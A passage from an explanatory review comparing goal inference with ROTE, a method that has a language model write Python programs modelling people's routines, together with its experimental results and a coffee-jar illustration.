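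Jung's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment in which a robot built his way performs better. He acknowledges that existing systems of the kind he favours handle only specific tasks, such as changing lanes or handing over an object.

### Predicting behaviour without goals

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) also doubt that every action calls for a theory about someone's mind. When a pedestrian waits at a crossing, a driver only needs to know the routine, which is to wait for the green light and then walk, and doesn't need to know where she is going.

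Their method, ROTE, represents such routines as computer code. ROTE gives a language model a record of someone's actions, and the model writes many short Python programs that might produce them. ROTE then weighs these programs by Bayes' rule, much as inverse planning weighs goals.

Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, to allow for slips. For example, with six possible actions and ε set at 0.1, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02, so one wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that got that step right. ROTE then runs the most likely programs to predict what the person will do next. Once it has these programs, it can predict further ahead with little compute, without using the language model again.

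Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out routines in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE predicted their moves better than a program that inferred goals and beliefs, and about as well as 25 human observers. The test suited ROTE because the ten people were following assigned routines. Even so, the human observers were much better at predicting the patrol and tasks with a clear goal, such as moving the pink blocks. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape.

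In a household simulator, ROTE also did best at predicting the next action of an agent controlled by a language model. But restricting its programs to a fixed set of states and rules made them much less accurate there, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better. The two approaches also overlap, since a program that searches for every green block and stops when it has found them effectively encodes a goal.

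ROTE drops Jung's first assumption, since it doesn't trace behaviour back to a wish. It keeps the other two, because it infers the routine by observing behaviour from outside.

A robot that is meant to help can avoid mistaking a person's objective if it only predicts her behaviour. In the earlier example, somebody has refilled a coffee drinker's jar with decaffeinated. A robot that infers objectives may become certain that she is avoiding caffeine and start buying decaffeinated for her. ROTE would learn only that she goes to that jar every morning, which is true. It could have the jar and a cup ready for her, but its program would give it no reason to tell her that she had the wrong coffee.
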